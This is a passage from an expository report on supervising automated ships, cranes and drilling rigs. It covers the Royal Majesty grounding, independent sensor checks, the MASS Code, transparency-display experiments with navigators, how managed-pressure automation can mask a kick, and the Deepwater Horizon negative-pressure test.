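Correct information was available on the bridge throughout. The ship carried a receiver for Loran-C, a land-based radio positioning system, which showed the right position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The ship was many miles off course by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers. The autopilot could receive data from both, but the NTSB found that its configuration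 did not allow it to compare them. The depth sounder might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding if its alarm had been set to the usual 3 metres, but somebody had left it at zero, the harbour setting.

The officers also explained away what they and others saw. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west. Glare from the low sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and he thought the displays made that unnecessary. His successor on watch never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights high above the water, which were on radio towers on Nantucket, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The officer acknowledged the reports but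 did nothing. A fishing boat radioed for a cruise ship at the Royal Majesty's true position. The NTSB thought it reasonable for the officer not to answer, since he believed he was 17 miles away.

The accident caused no injuries but cost about $7 million. It shows that an independent source helps only if somebody compares it with the main one. The NTSB suggested that the officers had stopped doing so because the GPS had been reliable for more than three years. A remote operator would have had fewer chances to notice the lights and the colour of the water, because they would have been visible only through cameras. However, software in a control centre could compare two positions every few seconds indefinitely.

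### How independent the possible checks are

One simple check is to show an unprocessed camera picture next to the fused one. The unprocessed picture bypasses the detection and fusion software, so the operator can spot a boat that the software has missed or mislabelled. But it still depends on the same camera, lens and data link as the automation, and both the operator and the software may miss a boat only a few pixels long. A frozen picture can also look normal, but a clock that the camera itself adds to each image lets the operator see whether the picture is live.

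An operator can check radar against AIS, the Automatic Identification System through which larger ships broadcast their identity, position and course. Radar detects reflections whether or not the other vessel cooperates, while AIS relies on the other vessel's equipment. Many small boats carry no AIS, so a radar echo without a matching broadcast is normal. A nearby ship that broadcasts its position but produces no echo suggests that the radar or the broadcast is wrong.

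The same comparison can expose an error in the ship's own position. Radar measures where another ship is relative to the antenna, while AIS gives that ship's latitude and longitude. If the ship's own position is wrong by a mile, every AIS symbol on the radar screen will be a mile from its echo, in the same direction. The test may fail if somebody jams or fakes satellite signals across an area, because the other ships may then broadcast wrong positions too.

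Adding a different type of sensor removes some shared causes of failure but not others. A thermal camera works in the dark, when an ordinary camera sees little, but thick fog weakens both. Two GPS receivers protect a ship against a loose cable but not against jamming. The United States has switched off its Loran-C radio navigation system, so a ship there now needs something else, such as radar bearings to the coast or the depth of the water, to check its satellite position. If the extra sensor's data passes through the same fusion software before it reaches the operator, the software can discard that sensor's correct detections too.

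A watchdog is a small separate device that monitors a few simple quantities and raises an alarm or stops the machine when one goes outside its limits. On a crane, it might measure hoist speed and load. On a ship, it might check that the navigation computer is still responding and that the water is deep enough. Because it does so little, engineers can test it thoroughly. It needs its own sensors, computer and power supply, since a watchdog program on the navigation computer stops when that computer does. Markussen and colleagues similarly say that a manual override running on the same hardware as the AI is not an independent barrier. A watchdog can't detect that a crane's software has wrongly classified a person as a bollard.

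A person on site can check the machine without relying on the cameras or the link. They can smell burning insulation, look behind an obstruction or answer a specific question, such as whether all four corners of a container are free. But on the bridge of the Royal Majesty, the officer on duty trusted the screen over two lookouts. The check is useful only if the person on site looks at the machine or its surroundings before hearing what the screen shows, and the operator takes any contradiction seriously. When nobody is aboard a ship, a coastal traffic centre with its own radar can provide some of the same help.

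Operators can also test the automation against things they already know. A crane operator can lift a known weight at the start of a shift to check the crane's load reading. A ship's operator can note the distance at which the software detects a charted buoy or a regular ferry, and suspect a fault if that distance shrinks. A real object tests the whole system from lens to screen, whereas an artificial target that engineers feed into the software would not reveal a dirty lens. Neither kind of test can show how the system will handle something it has never encountered.

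Someone still has to interpret the raw evidence. Markussen and colleagues argue that understanding the process under control will usually be far more valuable for this than understanding how the AI works. On a ship, that means knowing that red lights high above the water do not belong beside an offshore traffic lane. A driller can't see the bottom of the well and has only measurements to compare.

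### A copy of the ship's software ashore

Porathe proposes running an exact copy of the ship's decision-making software in the remote operations centre. While the link to the ship works, the copy receives the same information as the original, so it should make the same decisions. If the link fails, the operator's camera and radar pictures go blank, but the copy keeps running for a while from the last data it received. It shows the operator a simulated view of what the ship is probably doing. It might also receive AIS reports about the surrounding traffic through coastal radio or other vessels.

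This could be useful during short gaps, because an operator who has followed a plausible simulation does not have to reassess the whole situation when the picture returns. Porathe acknowledges that the simulation soon goes out of date. If a fishing boat crosses the ship's path a minute after the link fails, the real ship may turn while the simulated ship continues straight ahead. The display must therefore make it clear that the operator is watching a prediction. The proposal is also untested, as Porathe developed it at a desk during the pandemic without interviewing or testing any users.

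An exact copy of the ship's program is almost useless for checking whether the ship's computer has interpreted its surroundings correctly. If the original classifies a towed barge as a separate ship that is safe to pass behind, the copy will too, and the operator will see two systems agree. The copy can still help to detect faults in the computer. Given the same inputs, the two should normally produce the same output, so a difference could reveal damaged hardware, corrupted data or an update that reached only one of them. A shore system would be a better check on the computer's interpretation if a different team built it, or if it used different data, such as coastal radar.

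Porathe describes a similar dependence in another of his proposals, a display that would open automatically in an emergency to brief the operator. The display won't open if the ship's software hasn't recognised a problem, and it will show the operator the wrong information if the software's diagnosis is wrong.

### Verification in the MASS Code

Under paragraph 8.7.1.2 of the International Maritime Organization's MASS Code, onboard crew and remote operators should be able to "verify system-initiated decisions, as appropriate". Under paragraph 10.7.2, software designers should also provide "timely indicators of task status" so that crew and operators can verify the accuracy of the system's output and the effectiveness of its performance at any time.

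The system that carries out a task normally also supplies the indicator of the task's status. The Royal Majesty's console had such an indicator, which wrongly showed the ship on track. Paragraph 10.7.2 does not require the indicators to draw on a separate source, so a designer could satisfy its wording with a display that repeats the software's mistake.

The Code is stricter about the operator's power to intervene. Under section 16.5, the means of overriding a navigation system should be simple to operate, let the operator take control immediately, and be "independent of the systems that they control". The override should therefore still work if the navigation computer crashes.

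Two provisions on particular systems come closer to independent checking. Under paragraph 20.2.4, the means of detecting a fire and the means of confirming it should be independent of each other (expected performance 4). For example, a smoke detector might raise the alarm and a camera confirm it. Under paragraph 19.2.2, "an independent/supervising function, or human operator" should be able to supervise the ship's stability-monitoring system continuously and detect its failures or degraded performance (expected performance 8). The wording allows for a human operator who sees only the stability system's own output, although such a person would have trouble detecting much.

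None of the Code's 24 chapters contains a comparable general rule for the operator's information. The remote control station should provide "sufficient and accurate" data, and the navigation system should make its information and analysis accessible. A screen could meet both provisions while sharing all its sensors and fusion software with the automation. The operator would then be able to override the system but would not know enough to decide when to do so.

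The chapter on risk assessment partly fills the gap. Paragraph 7.9 asks designers to consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and to rely mainly on independent layers of protection, in proportion to the risk. If a company counts its remote operator as one of those layers, an authority that reads the assessment carefully could reasonably ask what the operator would see if the fusion software failed. One reason the Code is more specific about fire may be that a fire in a closed compartment is much easier to confirm than the contents of an open stretch of sea.

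### How much independence is enough

Designers can reasonably object that full independence is expensive. It requires a second set of sensors with their own computers and power, a second data link, and people to maintain it all. If the extra video has to share the existing link, it leaves less bandwidth for the video the operator already uses. The operator also has another display to compare, at a workstation that may already have a dozen screens.

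Independent sources also disagree for harmless reasons. Suppose that a comparison of two sensors raises one false warning an hour and one real one a month. Over a month of continuous watches, the operators will see about 720 false warnings for each real one and will probably learn to dismiss them all. A wider tolerance would reduce the false warnings, but it would also delay the real one. When two sources disagree, the operator cannot tell from them alone which is wrong, and needs a third source or an action that is safe in either case, such as slowing down.

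An occasional check is enough when errors grow slowly. The Royal Majesty drifted about 17 miles off course in 33 hours, or roughly half a mile an hour. Its officers expected GPS and Loran-C to agree to within a mile in the open sea. If the drift was steady, comparing the two every hour with a tolerance of two miles would have revealed the fault after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding, without any new equipment.

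Partial independence is also enough where something else limits the harm. Markussen and colleagues list operational restrictions among their barriers, such as keeping people out of the area where a machine is working. A fence around an automated container stack protects people even if nobody detects a fault. Inside the fence, a detection error may damage a container, and raw video from the crane's own cameras probably gives a supervisor a good enough check. The supervisor and the software still rely on the same cameras, but the supervisor no longer depends on the software's interpretation of the video.

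Wide safety margins also help. Markussen and colleagues point out that people have difficulty spotting small deviations from normal, which is dangerous when a process runs close to its limits. A navigator whose route stays two miles from the nearest shoal can discover a half-mile position error late and still avoid running aground. In a channel 200 metres wide, the same error would put the ship aground before anyone had checked its position.

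Partial independence is not enough where a missed object can kill someone within seconds, as when a ship enters a crowded harbour or a crane lifts a load near people. The operator has no time to compare pictures, so a separate system has to detect the danger and stop the machine automatically. Without such a system, the company can keep people out of the way or leave the function under manual control. Markussen and colleagues expect the lack of independent detection to limit where the oil and gas industry can safely introduce AI, even in control systems, which have less strict rules for software development than safety systems do.

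## Displays that show what the automation has detected and intends

Operators cannot compare raw video with a second sensor every minute of a watch, so most of the time they rely on the automation's own display. The display's designers decide how much it shows. A sparse display might show only a ship moving along a line, while a very transparent one would also show what the software has detected, its planned actions and its level of confidence.

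Designers usually arrange the information on these displays in layers that follow the software's steps, from acquiring data to deciding what to do. Each layer takes up screen space and some of the operator's attention, so designers have to choose which ones to show and in what order.

### A head-on encounter in three layers

In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues worked through these choices for a radar screen showing two ships meeting head-on. They started from the decision and went backwards, reasoning that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then how it arrived at its plan.

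The first layer shows the supervised ship at the centre of the screen, with a line marking its planned track in three six-minute steps. The letters "GW" mean that the ship intends to give way, and a panel lists its current and next actions. The supervisor can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard and where it should be over the next 18 minutes, but not which of the several other ships on the radar it is turning to avoid.

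The second layer adds the software's analysis. The oncoming ship appears in red because the software predicts that it will pass too close, and labels identify it as "head-on" and a "motor vessel". Another ship appears in orange because it matters during the turn. Markings around the supervised ship show where it has room to manoeuvre in the next six minutes, and tables list details of the other ships and the factors behind the choice of speed. This detail lets a supervisor disagree with a specific part of the analysis. For example, the camera might show that the red "motor vessel" is trawling. In that case, the collision regulations require the supervised ship to keep clear, and the trawler might not turn away as an ordinary ship would.

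The third layer adds the input data. A green circle marks each object the software is tracking, and tables show the condition of the sensors. The supervisor can spot an untracked radar echo by its missing circle, but only if the circles are drawn over the raw radar picture.

The same order would suit an automated stacking crane. The display would show the container's planned path first, then the stack heights and clearances the software has calculated, then the state of each laser and camera. If the display lists a stack as three containers high but the video shows four, the supervisor knows that something is wrong and where to look.

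None of the three layers shows directly how uncertain the software's estimates are. A predicted track drawn as a thin line looks equally certain along its whole length, although the error grows with time. A ship at 12 knots covers 3.6 nautical miles in 18 minutes, so if the software's estimate of its course is two degrees off, the predicted position at the end is about 230 metres too far to one side. A band that widens along the track would show this growing error.

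*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2026) describes other ways to show uncertainty. One design colours the chart according to the safety margin that remains when sensor data are noisy, and another gives a confidence level with the manoeuvre it recommends. Operators may dislike such additions. Bhaskara's review for Australia's defence science agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, cites a study in which information about uncertainty lowered a display's usability scores. Lower scores are a poor reason to leave the information out, since a display can be less pleasant to use and still lead to better decisions.

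### The experiments with navigators

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, tested such layers on 34 navigators, who had to interpret what an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system was doing in sixteen traffic situations. The display had four versions, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The situations had two levels of complexity, which the group had defined in earlier design work by how much room the ship had to manoeuvre. In a simple situation the ship could turn either way, while in a complex one a buoy or another vessel blocked some of its options.

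| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse, except that transparency cancelled the loss of understanding |
| Mental workload | No increase | Higher |
| Time to comprehend the system's decisions and plans | Longer when the display showed the reasoning | Longer |

The extra information did not raise the navigators' workload, though a fuller screen might be expected to. In complex traffic, transparency preserved their understanding of the system's reasoning, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but the traffic still slowed them and raised their workload.

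The experiment used qualified participants and is good evidence about understanding, but much weaker evidence about catching mistakes. The group developed traffic situations in which the ship was never in conflict with more than one other vessel at a time, and left out bad weather and technical failures. A navigator could do well just by reading the system's intentions correctly. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which includes the experiment, calls transparency an important prerequisite for safe supervision. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but they don't show what else supervision needs.

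A second set of experiments had more mixed results. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested several transparency layers on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. They measured situation awareness with a standard technique, pausing the simulation to ask participants what was going on. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers did not improve all three levels of situation awareness evenly, and Madsen and colleagues saw a tendency toward passive decisions.

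In *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, a 2024 presentation, Madsen lists refraining from intervention when necessary among the aims of good design. However, an observer cannot easily tell whether a supervisor who leaves a competent system alone is doing this or has stopped thinking. Researchers can tell the difference only in trials where the system is about to do something wrong.

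The benefit may also depend on the kind of automation the display explains. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments with licensed crews in full nuclear power plant simulators. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the workings of local automatic devices, such as controllers and the interlocks that block an action until certain conditions are met. In the third, software with its own displays carried out whole procedures, and the benefit did not reappear. Showing a driller which interlock is stopping the hoist would resemble the first two experiments. Collision avoidance at sea is closer to the third, because the software assesses a whole situation rather than applying one rule.

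### How many studies tested operators

Far more papers discuss transparent displays than test them. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, analysed fourteen articles and found varied definitions of transparency and mixed results. All fourteen were empirical, but the review included qualitative work, so fewer than fourteen may have tested a display on operators.

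Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships, published between 2015 and March 2025. Judging by the methods the review lists, only about a dozen tested people in an experiment or simulator exercise, and some participants were students or cadets. About a quarter of the studies are literature reviews. The review omits the experiment with 34 navigators, so the count is incomplete, but only many such omissions would change the proportion much.

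Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the designs are still prototypes or 3D simulations, with little evidence from ships in service. They also cite a researcher's complaint that most guidelines for improving trust and transparency rest on subjective experience. A shipping company that asks its supplier for a "transparent" display is therefore requesting something few people have tested in shipping.

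### Trust and over-reliance

A display can be clear and still wrong, for example when it relies on the same faulty sensor as the automation. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that adds errors to a ship's picture of its surroundings to test how they affect its collision avoidance. Mistakes can also enter at later stages. The collision regulations use phrases such as "safe distance" without giving a number, so programmers have to choose one. Some of the displays that Zhang and colleagues describe score how well a manoeuvre complies with a rule. These scores look like measurements but partly reflect how programmers interpreted the rule.

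Operators can err by accepting the automation's output when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance, or by overriding it when it is right. Operators with well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's actual reliability, avoid both errors. Higher trust is therefore an improvement only if operators had been trusting the system too little.

A display can raise an operator's overall accuracy while making the operator worse at catching the automation's mistakes. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. With a plain display, the operator accepts 80% of both kinds, and so correctly accepts 760 good manoeuvres and rejects 10 bad ones, making 770 correct decisions. A more persuasive display raises acceptance to 96% of both kinds. The operator now makes 914 correct decisions but rejects only 2 of the 50 bad manoeuvres. An experimenter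 who measured only overall accuracy would report a large improvement and miss the drop in bad manoeuvres caught.

Studies in which the automation makes many errors are more informative. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), participants managed a group of unmanned vehicles with a software agent whose recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions, so accepting every recommendation would have been a bad strategy. Performance and trust both rose with more transparency, which is evidence that a good display can help people tell sound advice from unsound. But an agent that is wrong so often keeps people suspicious. A ship's supervisor may see one serious error in months of good decisions, and according to Endsley, awareness is lowest under these conditions.

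In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied human-robot teams in which the robot departed from its expected behaviour, and found that people's trust stayed stable when the robot was highly transparent. That is desirable if the robot had a good reason, but the same explanation could also reassure someone who ought to be worried.

Reported trust is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe exercises in a ship's bridge simulator in which 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in the automation. Many still relied on compromised systems in the first runs, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned it. The review concludes that explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust. This may not be a problem for oversight, provided that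 researchers also measure how many errors people catch.

Saghafian and colleagues' review of human oversight relays four questions that users should be able to answer about an automated system: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. A layered display can help with the first. The second and third concern the system's record over many encounters, which a display of the current encounter does not show. An operator could learn that record from training or from a log of past failures, such as a list of the kinds of boat the software tends to miss. The fourth depends on controls as much as on displays.

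### The time it takes to read

Van de Merwe and colleagues found that showing the system's reasoning slowed comprehension, and they warned developers to take care in time-critical uses. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports that transparency improved people's performance and trust calibration in a simulated base-defence task, but also slowed their responses. There was no such delay in the unmanned-vehicle experiment with the often mistaken agent, even though the task was similar. Transparency evidently doesn't always slow people down, and the layout of the screen may matter as much as the amount of information on it.

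Whether a delay matters depends on the machine. If the reasoning layer takes ten seconds longer to read, two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each come about 120 metres closer in that time. Their closing speed is 24 knots, so if they were four nautical miles apart, they had ten minutes before meeting, and the supervisor has used a sixtieth of that time to learn why the ship is turning. A crane trolley moving at 4 metres per second would cover 40 metres in the same ten seconds. An explanation cannot help a crane supervisor during a fast movement, though it might help before the crane starts or after it has stopped.

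### Detail on demand

Designers can address this by keeping the plan on the screen at all times and letting the operator open the reasoning and input data when needed. The order of van de Merwe and colleagues' layers suits this arrangement, because the first layer gives the minimum a supervisor needs and the others support further investigation. Bhaskara's review also supports limiting what the display shows, since it found that the highest level of transparency was not always the best.

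When a display shows detail only on demand, operators open the deeper layers after becoming suspicious, and a plausible top layer gives them no cause for suspicion. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a correct second position on the bridge but did not compare it properly. A supervisor who sees a smooth planned track has even less reason to ask whether the software is tracking every echo. The display should therefore always show some information, above all the raw picture and any sensor that has dropped out. A company could also require supervisors to open the full display at set times, such as on entering a channel, while there is still time to read it.

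With adaptive transparency, software chooses what the display shows instead of the operator. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues found that research had moved towards this approach and away from permanently showing a lot of information. Zhang and colleagues propose software that estimates the operator's workload and trust from response times, past interventions and possibly physiological signals. It combines these estimates with the traffic, the weather and the state of the ship to decide whether to show an overview, the reasons, the uncertainty, the alternatives or a short explanation for an emergency takeover. Porathe's emergency display, which opens by itself, is a similar but simpler idea.

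The proposal is a framework and still needs testing. It might reduce clutter, but it puts another piece of software between the operator and the evidence. If the collision-avoidance system has missed a boat, it will report a low risk, and the display manager may then show less detail when the operator most needs it. It would be safer to let the software add information but never remove the raw picture, and to let the operator switch the adaptation off.

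### Explanations in words

Some designs explain the automation in sentences. The simplest add a line naming the collision rule that the software has applied. Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, argue that operators need to see the AI's decisions clearly and be able to carry out an alternative easily. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, propose giving people who supervise collision avoidance contrastive explanations, which give the reason for one manoeuvre over another. If the navigator would have slowed down, the explanation might be that slowing down would have left the ship too close to a second vessel. Experienced supervisors are likely to question a plan in this way because they usually have an alternative in mind.

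An operator can listen to spoken prompts while watching the video. Zhang and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which voice prompts improved the situation awareness and decisions of novice navigators. Experts might gain less because they already know where to look. But spoken prompts compete with radio calls and alarms, and an operator can't skim them as they can a screen.

In a 2024 simulator study, Hodne and colleagues tested a conversational interface that used VHF, the radio on which ships talk to each other and to the shore. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reports that people trusted the interface less than a human officer. Hodne and colleagues argued for connecting such interfaces more closely to the ship's automation and for keeping oversight in the remote operations centre. The lower trust is justified if the interface is less dependable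 than an officer, but if it is as dependable, other ships may hesitate over a sound message.

Christensen and colleagues have since worked with vision-language models, which interpret pictures and answer in text. Ordinary collision avoidance treats a boat flying a diver's flag as just another obstacle to pass. A vision-language model can recognise that the flag means people are in the water, and the researchers' system gives the operator a brief reason for the cautious action it selects. Models that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the slower models' ability to interpret such scenes. However, the same model also generates the reason, which can sound convincing even if it did not determine the choice, so the operator should check the camera picture for the flag.

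## Supervising a well that cannot be observed directly

A ship's supervisor who doubts the display can check it against a camera picture of the sea, but a driller has no such view of the bottom of a well, which may be several kilometres down a hole narrower than a dinner plate and full of opaque fluid. Drillers infer conditions there from pressures, flows and volumes, most of which they measure at the surface. Automation makes this harder because some of its adjustments change the readings that would reveal trouble.

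### The pressure at the bottom of the hole

Crews pump drilling fluid, which they call mud, down the drill pipe and out through the bit. It carries broken rock back up the annulus, the space between the pipe and the wall of the hole, and its weight keeps oil, gas and water from flowing into the well. The pressure under a standing column of mud is roughly P = ρgh, where ρ is the mud's density, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the vertical depth. For mud with a density of 1,200 kg/m³ in a well 3,000 metres deep, the pressure at the bottom is 1,200 × 9.81 × 3,000, or about 35 megapascals (MPa), about 350 times atmospheric pressure.

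If the pressure of the fluid in the rock exceeds the pressure of the mud, fluid flows into the well and a kick begins. If the mud's pressure is too high, it cracks the rock and mud drains into the cracks. The driller has to keep the mud's pressure between these two limits, and the gap can be narrow. During pumping, friction in the annulus adds to the pressure at the bottom, which leaves less room below the upper limit.

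BP ran out of room in this way in April 2010 at its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter in the report of the US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, explains that the well needed mud of about 14.0 pounds per gallon (1,680 kg/m³) to hold back the reservoir. BP's engineers calculated that with the pumps running, this mud would press on the rock as hard as mud of nearly 14.5 pounds per gallon. The rock had already cracked once, so BP stopped drilling about 560 metres short of the planned depth.

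Drillers control the pressure mainly through the density of the mud and the speed of the pumps. Moving the pipe also changes the pressure, because the pipe acts like a loose piston. Pulling it out too fast reduces the pressure beneath it, and lowering it too fast increases the pressure.

Instruments near the bit can measure the pressure there, but they usually send their readings up as pulses in the mud, often at only a few bits per second. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2023) describes drill pipe with built-in wiring, which is far faster but much more expensive. No instrument measures the pressure in rock that the bit has not yet reached, so engineers estimate it. Rock fragments and gas from the bottom give direct evidence, but they arrive late. If the annulus holds 100 m³ and the pumps move 2,000 litres a minute,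 the fragments and gas take 50 minutes to reach the surface.

Measurements from a well can be wrong. The drilling consultant John de Wardt told an industry panel in August 2026 that a 2014 study of six rigs had found about 24% of the data to be inaccurate, including mud volumes. He doubts the problem has gone away (Whitfield, 2026, *AI still requires human expertise to close the loop*). A bad calibration contributed to a gas release on the rig Deepsea Bollsta, according to *Equinor Deepsea Bollsta investigation of well control incident*, published by the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil). The calibration error led people to misread measurements of the well, and they failed to detect gas behind a steel lining. The gas escaped when the crew cut through the lining.

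### How a kick shows at the surface

Liquid hardly compresses, so fluid entering at the bottom pushes mud out at the top almost at once. If the pumps send down 2,000 litres a minute and 2,200 come back, the excess reaches 1 m³ in five minutes. The excess mud collects in the pits, the tanks that hold the mud, and if the tanks in use have a combined surface of 50 m², their level rises by 2 centimetres. On a floating rig the mud can slosh by more than that, and averaging the readings to remove the sloshing delays the warning.

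The National Commission treats the volume in the pits as the most reliable sign of a kick when it is available, followed by the difference between flow in and flow out. Drill pipe pressure is more ambiguous. With the pumps at a steady rate, it may fall because light oil or gas has entered the annulus, or rise because the incoming fluid is pushing heavy mud up past the pipe. It can also change for reasons unrelated to a kick.

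The driller can settle the question by stopping the pumps and seeing whether mud keeps coming out. Even this flow check takes some judgement, because mud drains back from the surface pipes for a short while after the pumps stop, and mud that has seeped into small cracks under pumping pressure may flow out again.

The driller can't wait long for clearer evidence if the kick contains gas. In an annulus with a cross-section of 0.025 m², 1 m³ of gas replaces 40 metres of mud and lowers the pressure below it by about 0.4 MPa, which lets more gas in. The gas also expands as it rises. The National Commission reports that at Macondo it could expand more than a hundredfold between the seabed and the rig, pushing the mud above it faster and faster.

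### What automated drilling control takes over

Automated drilling control runs the hoist, the motor that turns the pipe, the pumps and the pipe-handling machines. Crews normally add pipe in stands about 30 metres long, so the same cycle repeats many times in a well. The table shows a typical division of work, though this varies between rigs.

| Stage | What the software does | What the driller still does |
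|---|---|---|
| Drilling ahead | Lowers the pipe to keep a steady weight on the bit, turns it and damps twisting vibrations | Sets targets and limits; watches flow, pit volume and pressure |
| Stopping to add pipe | Lifts the bit off the bottom, then stops rotation and pumps in a set order | Checks that the returning flow dies away as usual |
| Adding a stand | Moves the pipe into place and screws the joint together | Makes sure the drill floor is clear; deals with jams |
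| Starting again | Brings the pumps up gradually to protect the rock, then returns the bit to the bottom | Compares pressure and flow with their values before the stop |
| Pulling pipe out or running it in | Limits the speed to keep the pressure within bounds | Checks that the volume of mud matches the volume of steel moved |

The right-hand column lists most of the tasks involved in detecting a kick, although early kick detection software can help by continuously comparing flows and volumes. Some systems can also intervene if the operator does not. *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations* (Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues, 2025) describes one that warns the operator as a limit approaches and allows manual intervention until the operation has passed the limit by more than a safe margin, after which the system acts without waiting for the operator.

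In a webinar covered by JPT's *Societies Tackle Human Challenges of Automation*, Shashi Talya, who manages drilling automation at the service company Halliburton, described the result as a hybrid job in which drillers keep some of their old manual tasks and must also work out when they need to assist the automation. The cabin is already crowded with screens, and a remote centre that copied these displays for several rigs would multiply the load.

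These systems are in regular use. The research centre DigiWells (2025) expected every floating rig on the Norwegian shelf to have one by the end of that year. Some also take commands from outside the rig. Transport Topics' *AI Promises Faster Oil Drilling and More US Crude Supply* describes an AI program that took control of a rig in North Dakota and locked out the human operator, while staff watched from Houston.

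When control can pass between a rig's own software, a program on a distant server and a person, the driller has to know which of them is acting. Minutes of a 2026 industry meeting, published by the drilling contractors' association IADC (2026), list as a necessity a display that shows which system is in control and what it is doing. The minutes also include the question of what changes if the driller cannot manage the automation directly.

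### Managed-pressure drilling

In conventional drilling, changing the mud's density is slow because the new mud has to circulate through the well. Managed-pressure drilling adds a faster way to control pressure. A seal around the pipe closes off the top of the annulus, and the returning mud leaves through an adjustable valve called a choke. Closing the choke a little raises the pressure throughout the well.

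The pressure at the bottom is then the sum of the pressure from the mud's weight, the friction from pumping and the back-pressure from the choke. Suppose the mud contributes 35 MPa and friction another 2 MPa. When the pumps stop so the crew can add a new stand of pipe, the friction disappears, and without correction the pressure would drop from 37 to 35 MPa. If the fluid in the rock is at 36 MPa, a kick would begin every time the crew added pipe. The control software prevents this by closing the choke as the pumps slow down, until the back-pressure reaches 2 MPa. It opens the choke again as the pumps restart.

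The software continually reads flows and pressures, estimates the pressure at the bottom with a model of the well, compares the estimate with a target and moves the choke. The driller or a specialist sets the target, watches for signs that the model no longer fits the well and decides when to stop. Ottermo and colleagues note that the method makes it easier to drill where the limits are close together and tracks volumes more accurately than conventional drilling, which should help detect kicks. BP used it with autonomous drilling in October 2025 at its Atlantis field, under about 2,100 metres of water, and JPT's *BP Optimizes 'On the Go' Using Automated Drilling Through MPD* reports that the company is now confident enough to use it more widely.

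But the well then depends on the choke. In the example above, the mud alone cannot hold back the fluid in the rock, so a driller who distrusts the automation can't simply switch it off. Somebody or something has to keep the right back-pressure on the well or close the blowout preventer.

Ottermo and colleagues describe a case from the rig Mærsk Gallant. A sensor failed, and the automatic choke opened too far because the wrong data made it correct for a pressure problem that did not exist. The pressure in the well fell until the drilling team understood what was happening.

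### How the automation can hide a kick

Bainbridge warned that automation can conceal a fault by compensating for it, as a choke controller can do with a kick. When the choke opening is fixed, the back-pressure rises roughly with the square of the flow. If the back-pressure is 2 MPa, a kick that increases the returning flow by 10% should raise it to 2 × 1.1², or about 2.4 MPa. The driller would see the jump, and the extra 0.4 MPa would push back against the kick.

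A controller with a fixed target of 2 MPa opens the choke by about 10% to prevent a pressure rise, so the pressure trace stays flat while the well keeps flowing. The choke position and flow meter still show the change, but a driller who learned to watch pressure is looking at the one reading that the software holds constant. A good system would compare flow in with flow out and raise an alarm if they differ. It could also display the choke position beside the pressure, so that the driller can see how much the controller is adjusting the choke to keep the pressure steady.

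Drillers traditionally treat a sudden increase in drilling speed as a hint that the bit has entered softer, more porous rock, which may contain fluid under higher pressure. If software is keeping the speed constant, it reduces the weight on the bit when the rock softens, so the driller has to notice the drop in weight instead of a change in speed.

Automation can also produce false signs of trouble. Ottermo and colleagues describe software that repeatedly applies and lifts a speed limit as the pipe comes out of the hole. This makes the load on the hook vary, and the driller may perceive jerks in the pipe. Some drillers accept this, while others would rather have full control. A driller who has learned that the automation causes jerks may dismiss one caused by the pipe catching on the wall of the hole.

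### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

Drillers can also see a correct reading and reject it. On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean, was preparing to leave the Macondo well so that BP could later bring it into production. Contractors had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to seal the reservoir. The crew was about to replace much of the heavy mud above the cement with seawater, which would lower the pressure at the bottom by about 2,350 pounds per square inch (psi), or 16 MPa. The reservoir would then have a higher pressure than the well, and only the cement would hold it back.

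The crew first ran a negative-pressure test on the cement. They reproduced the lower pressure while they could still reverse it, released the remaining pressure through the drill pipe and closed the pipe at the top. If the cement was sound, the pressure would stay at zero and nothing would flow. On the first attempt, they could not get the pressure below 266 psi, and it jumped to 1,262 psi when they closed the pipe. They stopped a leak past a seal in the blowout preventer and tried again. The pressure fell to zero but climbed back to at least 773 psi. On the third attempt, it rose from zero to 1,400 psi (nearly 10 MPa).

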